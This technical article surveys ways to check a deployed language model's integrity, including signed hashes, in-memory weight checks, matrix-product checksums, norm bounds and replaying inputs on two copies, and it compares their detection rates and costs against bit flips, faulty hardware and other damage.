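A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number called a hash, often 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. A 256-bit hash has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, so many that nobody can in practice find a second file with the same hash. An operator that recorded the hash of an approved model can therefore check later whether its copy has changed by computing the hash again.

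Comparing a file's hash with the recorded one cannot rule out tampering if an attacker can replace both the file and the recorded hash. Publishers can address this by digitally signing the hash, so that users can verify the signature with the publisher's public key.

Shared tools for signing models are recent. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) presented one that handles models of any format and size, developed within the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). OpenSSF argues that models need signatures because the team that trains a large model is generally not the team that deploys it. A publisher can sign with its own keys or with Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to an online identity. To verify a model signed with Sigstore, the user gives the tool the model, the signature and the identity that supposedly signed it (Sigstore, *Taming the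 Wild West of ML*). HiddenLayer, a security company that helps lead the project, says Nvidia is adopting the format for its model catalogue. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, also aims at tamper-proof records about models.

A verified signature confirms only that a model's files match those the publisher signed. If a faulty GPU altered the weights during training, or the trainer planted a backdoor, the signature on the finished file is still valid. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) overstates this when it claims that a verified signature confirms the model is "exactly what was intended by its creators".

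An operator that quantizes a model or converts it to another format creates a new file, which the publisher's signature does not cover. The operator has to test and sign the new version itself.

### Checking the weights in memory

A hash check at loading covers only the file on disk, and the weights may then stay in memory for weeks. To detect a bit that flips during that time, the operator has to hash the weights in memory and compare the result with an earlier hash. Serving software often rearranges the weights or divides them among GPUs as it loads them, so the bytes in memory may not match the file. In that case the operator needs a second reference hash, calculated right after loading, but comparisons with it won't detect damage that occurred during loading.

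Seventy billion 16-bit weights take up 140 GB. A GPU that reads 3 TB a second needs about 0.05 seconds to read them:

140 GB / 3,000 GB per second ≈ 0.047 seconds

A check reads all the weights, and an ordinary language model reads nearly all of them for every step of generation, so a check takes at least as long as a step. Checking before every step would roughly halve the speed, while checking once a minute would take less than 0.1% of the time. With a check every minute, a flipped bit would affect replies for half a minute on average before the operator found it. These figures assume that the GPU does the check, and they leave out the time needed to compute the hash. Sending the weights to a CPU at 50 GB a second would take 2.8 seconds.

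A fingerprint based on the XOR operation is simpler and can save time. XOR gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree, so 0101 and 0011 combine to 0110. If a flip turns the first number into 0111, the result becomes 0100. One flip always changes the result, but a second flip at the same bit position in another number changes it back. Xia and colleagues use XOR fingerprints to compare the queries and keys that TrainSDC calculates twice. They add a second fingerprint that accounts for each number's position, so two errors are less likely to cancel.

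Early in-memory checks were for much smaller networks. *RADAR* (2021) divides 8-bit weights into groups, adds up each group with signs that depend on a secret key, and keeps a two-bit signature of the sum. It recalculates the signature whenever the processor fetches the weights, rather than on a schedule. But two bits have only four possible values, so some changes leave the signature the same. *HASHTAG* (2021) stores an 8-bit secret hash for each of a few chosen layers, which takes at most 257 bytes per layer. It reports perfect detection, but it checks only the minimum number of layers that achieved this against the attacks it tested, so damage in any other layer would go undetected.

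Liu and Chen caution that the overhead of such checks depends strongly on the hardware and on how the program reads memory. Their rotation method limits the harm from a bit flip but does not detect the flip.

Memory also holds the keys and values that the model calculated for earlier tokens. A server may reuse them for other requests that begin with the same text, so one bit flip can harm many replies even if all the weights are intact. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) proposes hashing each block of keys and values when it is complete and again before reuse. According to the paper, a fast, non-cryptographic hash is enough because bit flips change only a few bits.

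An operator can also compare copies of a model with one another. In large training runs, many machines hold the same weights and should apply the same updates. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers two language models, describes regularly comparing hashes of these copies. The comparisons mainly caught GPUs that miscalculated, but also exposed software bugs that would otherwise have made the copies drift apart slowly. The report traces a gradient length of about a million to corrupted arithmetic on a single machine, which had caused only subtle symptoms in earlier runs.

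Comparing hashes reveals an error only if it affects some copies and not others. If a GPU corrupts its gradient before the machines average their gradients, every copy receives the same wrong update and the hashes still match. An operator that serves many identical copies could use the same comparison to find one with a flipped bit.

### Checksums on matrix products

A matching hash does not show that the processor multiplies correctly. In 1984, Kuang-Hua Huang and Jacob Abraham introduced a way to check a matrix product without repeating it. Take the inputs x = (1, 1) and these weights:

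| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Input 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

An operator can check a layer's outputs against row sums stored while the weights were intact. Suppose the weights are 1 and 2 in the first row and 3 and 4 in the second, and both inputs are 1. The outputs are 1 + 3 = 4 and 2 + 4 = 6, which add up to 10. Multiplying the inputs by the row sums also gives 1 × 3 + 1 × 7 = 10. If the weight 4 later becomes 5, the outputs are 4 and 7, which add up to 11, but the stored row sums still give 10. The check also detects a processor that computes 7 instead of 6 from correct weights.

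In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the multiplication takes about 16.8 million steps per token. The check adds 4,096 multiplications and about twice as many additions, well under 0.1% of the work. In practice the overhead is much larger, partly because, as Huang and colleagues point out, the check requires extra reading from memory, which often limits a language model's speed.

A checksum cannot detect damage that occurred before the operator calculated it. If the 4 had become 5 beforehand, the row sums would be 3 and 8, and both calculations would give 11.

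Some methods always have this weakness because they never store a sum of the weights. They add up the inputs of several tokens, multiply the total by the current weights, and compare the result with the sum of the tokens' separate outputs. With a second token whose inputs are (1, 0), the total input is (2, 1). The damaged weights give outputs of (4, 7) for the first token and (1, 2) for the second, which add up to (5, 9). Multiplying (2, 1) by the damaged weights also gives (5, 9). The check passes because both calculations use the same wrong weight, so it can detect faulty arithmetic but not a weight that flipped before the multiplication.

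### Errors too small to separate from rounding

Computers round floating-point numbers, so the two sums differ slightly even on a healthy machine. The check therefore needs a tolerance, and it misses any error smaller than that. The classical tolerance is K × u, where K is the number of products in each output and u is the format's relative rounding error. The theory behind it holds only when K × u is at most 0.01. With K = 4,096, K × u is about 0.0005 for 32-bit numbers but 32 for bfloat16, so the formula is useless for bfloat16, which many language models use.

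Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, measured the rounding differences instead. He multiplied random bfloat16 matrices 20,000 times on one GPU and chose a tolerance that should give one false alarm per million multiplications. He then flipped one bit at a time in the finished products:

| Flipped bit | Detected |
|---|---|
| Upper four exponent bits | 83% |
| Lower four exponent bits | 69% |
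| Sign | 78% |
| Upper four fraction bits | 5% |
| Lowest three fraction bits | 0% |

The overall detection rate for exponent flips was 76%, below the 90% goal Khosla set before collecting any data.

The size of the errors explains most of these rates. With his matrices, the check allows an error of about 13 in the sum of a row, while a typical output is about 21. A sign flip changes an output by twice its value, so the check misses it if the output is smaller than about 6.6. This should happen about a quarter of the time, close to the 22% he measured. A flip in the lowest three fraction bits changes an output by at most about 3%, which is less than 1 for a typical output. The check also missed all 600 products in which he flipped four of these bits at once.

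Lowering the tolerance would cause more false alarms. A language model with 32 layers of seven weight matrices each has 224 products to check. At Khosla's rate, the check would raise a false alarm about once in every 4,500 prompts of 4,096 tokens, which is acceptable if the only consequence is one repeated multiplication. His results come from a single older GPU and random matrices, so the exact rates may not apply to a real model.

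*V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) estimates that the check is about 1,000 times more sensitive if it runs before the processor rounds its result to 16 bits. Running it at that point requires changes to the multiplication program.

### Errors that cancel

If the outputs in the small example are 5 and 5 instead of 4 and 6, their sum is still 10 and the check passes. A second sum that weights each output by its position catches this error, since 1 × 4 + 2 × 6 = 16 but 1 × 5 + 2 × 5 = 15. The two sums can also locate a single error. If the second output is 7 instead of 6, the ordinary sum is off by 1 and the weighted sum by 2. Dividing 2 by 1 gives 2, the position of the wrong output, and the computer can correct that output by subtracting 1.

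Larger patterns of errors can go undetected even when an operator checks both row sums and column sums. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (Napolean, Srivastava and Periathambi, 2026) gives an example with errors at the four corners of a rectangle, +1 and −1 in one row and −1 and +1 in another. The errors cancel in each row and column, so none of the sums change.

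To fix this, they weight the outputs by 1, α, α² and so on, where α is a random number drawn after the multiplication. The weighted errors in a row of N outputs then sum to a polynomial in α, which is zero for at most N − 1 values of α. With N = 2¹⁴ and about 2⁶¹ possible values of α, the chance of missing an error is below 2⁻⁴⁷, and with three independent draws it is below 2⁻¹⁴¹. The guarantee requires exact arithmetic, so it applies to models that multiply 8-bit integers but not to floating-point models.

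### Detection rates and costs in language models

In *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference*, Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues (2026) added checksums to four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and flipped between 1 and 256 bits in a layer's outputs. Most faults did not change the generated text. The check raised no false alarms, but it missed some faults that did change the text, including flips in low-order fraction bits.

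They compared the checksum with a cheaper test based on a simple inequality. An output is the product of a row of inputs a and a column of weights b, and its size cannot exceed the product of their lengths:

|a·b| ≤ ‖a‖ × ‖b‖

Any output above this limit must be wrong. In the four models, the limit test detected 99% as many faults as the checksum while using less computation. This is surprising because the limit is usually far above the true value, so the test should miss many errors that a good checksum catches. Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues suggest that the checksum's tolerance is just as loose in practice, in which case both tests catch mainly enormous values. In the small layer that assigns tokens to experts in a mixture-of-experts model, the limit test detected only 55% as many faults as the checksum.

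Huang and colleagues reduced the overhead by protecting only layers whose output is no wider than their input, because the other layers tend to dampen errors. They also tried generating the first token of each reply twice and starting again if the two differed, but this cannot reveal a damaged weight because both attempts use it.

| Method | Extra cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Checksums (Gao, Hua and Chen) | 12% of multiplication time | All flips in the top four exponent bits, at most 20% in the lowest |
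| Checksums (Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues) | 6–13% of running time | No false alarms, some harmful faults missed |
| Size limit (Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues) | Under 5% | 99% as many faults as checksums, but 55% in the expert-selection layer |
| Random weighting (Napolean and colleagues) | 30% lower throughput | All injected faults |
| Checksums on selected layers (Huang and colleagues) | About 31% of the cost of full protection | 80–90% of the lost accuracy recovered |
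| First token twice (Huang and colleagues) | 3.4% longer wait for the first token | 82% of harmful faults |

The results are not directly comparable because the researchers injected different faults and measured different things. Huang and colleagues estimated the 31% from the number of operations and did not measure running time. Random weighting seems to add a lot of computation, but it protected a medical model in which flipping one high-order bit during a multiplication changed the text of 85% of otherwise correct answers.

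*ReaLM* (2025) objects that strict checks waste time on errors a model can tolerate. According to Khosla, its thresholds allow perplexity to rise by 0.3 and accuracy to fall by 0.5%. Those thresholds may suit an operator who cares only about the quality of replies, but one who wants to replace failing hardware early also needs to know about harmless errors.

Tests on machines with real defects are less encouraging than these simulations. Ma and colleagues added checksums to training runs on machines known to miscalculate, and the check flagged errors frequently on only one of them. In earlier tests on another machine, almost 0.5% of the values in one part of the model were wrong, some by a factor of more than 1,000. They estimate that even if all these errors had fallen in one row, the row's sum would have changed only about fivefold, too little to exceed the check's tolerance.

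They also suggest that the hardware may have erred less often because the checksums slowed the calculation, and that some errors may occur outside matrix products. The earlier tests also used bfloat16, while the checksum runs used 32-bit numbers, so some machines may have made fewer errors in the later runs. Still, an operator should not take a passed checksum as proof that a machine is healthy.

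Attention needs its own version of the check because it applies a non-linear function between two matrix products. *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (2025) describes how to predict the sum of attention's final output. Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues left the products inside attention unprotected. Their check also cannot detect an error already present in stored keys and values, since it covers only the current multiplication.

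### Replaying the same inputs on two copies

An operator can test the whole calculation by sending a fixed set of inputs to the served copy and a reference copy, then comparing the results. This test covers the normalization layers and token selection as well as the matrix products. As with logprob tests, comparing token scores reveals smaller changes than comparing text.

On an ordinary server, two intact copies of a model may give different outputs for the same input, because rounding can make a sum depend on the order in which its terms are added. Between 256 and 512, for example, bfloat16 can represent only even numbers. Adding 256 + 1 + 1 from left to right gives 256, because 257 rounds back to 256 both times. Adding the two ones first gives 258. GPUs usually add in 32 bits, which makes the differences much smaller but does not eliminate them.

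The order in which a server adds floating-point numbers often changes with the number of requests it is handling, and this can slightly change the model's outputs. An operator comparing outputs therefore has to accept small differences, and may miss a small fault among them.

GPUs are not inherently random, though. Khosla repeated 44 different calculations on his GPU, and each gave identical bits every time. He warns that this may not hold for other hardware or software.

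Batch-invariant computation keeps other requests from affecting a result by adding up the terms for each request in the same order, however many requests the program is processing. If both copies also use the same type of processor, the same software and the same random seed, their results should match in every bit, and any difference is a reason to investigate. This method is somewhat slower, because the program can no longer divide the work in whatever way is fastest for each batch.

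Ma and colleagues used an exact comparison to find where defective machines made errors. They ran a healthy machine and a suspect one in lockstep and compared their results after each part of a layer. Both machines then continued with the healthy machine's result, so no error could spread to the next part and each difference could be traced to the calculation that had caused it.

Replay can only find faults that affect how the model processes the test inputs. If an expert in a mixture-of-experts model handles 4% of tokens, there is about a 13% chance that none of 50 test tokens reaches it (0.96⁵⁰ = 0.13). With 200 tokens, the chance is 0.03%. Intermittent faults take longer to find. If a fault appeared in one of 50 replays, the same rate as on the defective ByteDance GPU described earlier, an operator testing once an hour would take about two days on average to find it.

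If the two copies differ, the operator can hash the weights in memory. A changed hash suggests that the weights are the cause. If the hash is unchanged, the operator can repeat the test on another machine with the same software. The hardware is the likely cause if the difference disappears, and the software is if it remains.

### Which checks find which damage

In this table, an altered file is one that changed after the operator approved it, and a serving fault is an error in the software around the model, such as misrouted requests.

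| Check | Altered file | Flip in memory | Faulty arithmetic | Backdoor | Serving fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash at loading | Yes | No | No | Only if added to the file after approval | No |
| Repeated hash of memory | Only with a reference from the approved file | Yes, at the next check | No | Only if added after the reference hash | No |
| ECC | No | Repairs one flip per word and reports two | No | Stops only isolated flips | No |
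| Matrix checksums | Large changes, with weight sums from the approved file | Large changes, with stored weight sums | Large errors in matrix products | Unlikely | No |
| Replay on two copies | If it changes the test outputs | If it changes the test outputs | If the error recurs during the test | Unlikely without the trigger | If the test takes the same route as customers' requests |
| Benchmark | Only a clear loss of accuracy | Only a clear loss of accuracy | Only frequent or severe errors | No | If it affects enough of the test requests |
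| Logprob test | Most widespread changes | Probably only severe flips | Only frequent errors | Unlikely without the trigger | Some, but not errors in token selection |
| User reports | If replies get noticeably worse | If replies get noticeably worse | If errors are frequent | Unlikely | Often, but sometimes only after weeks |
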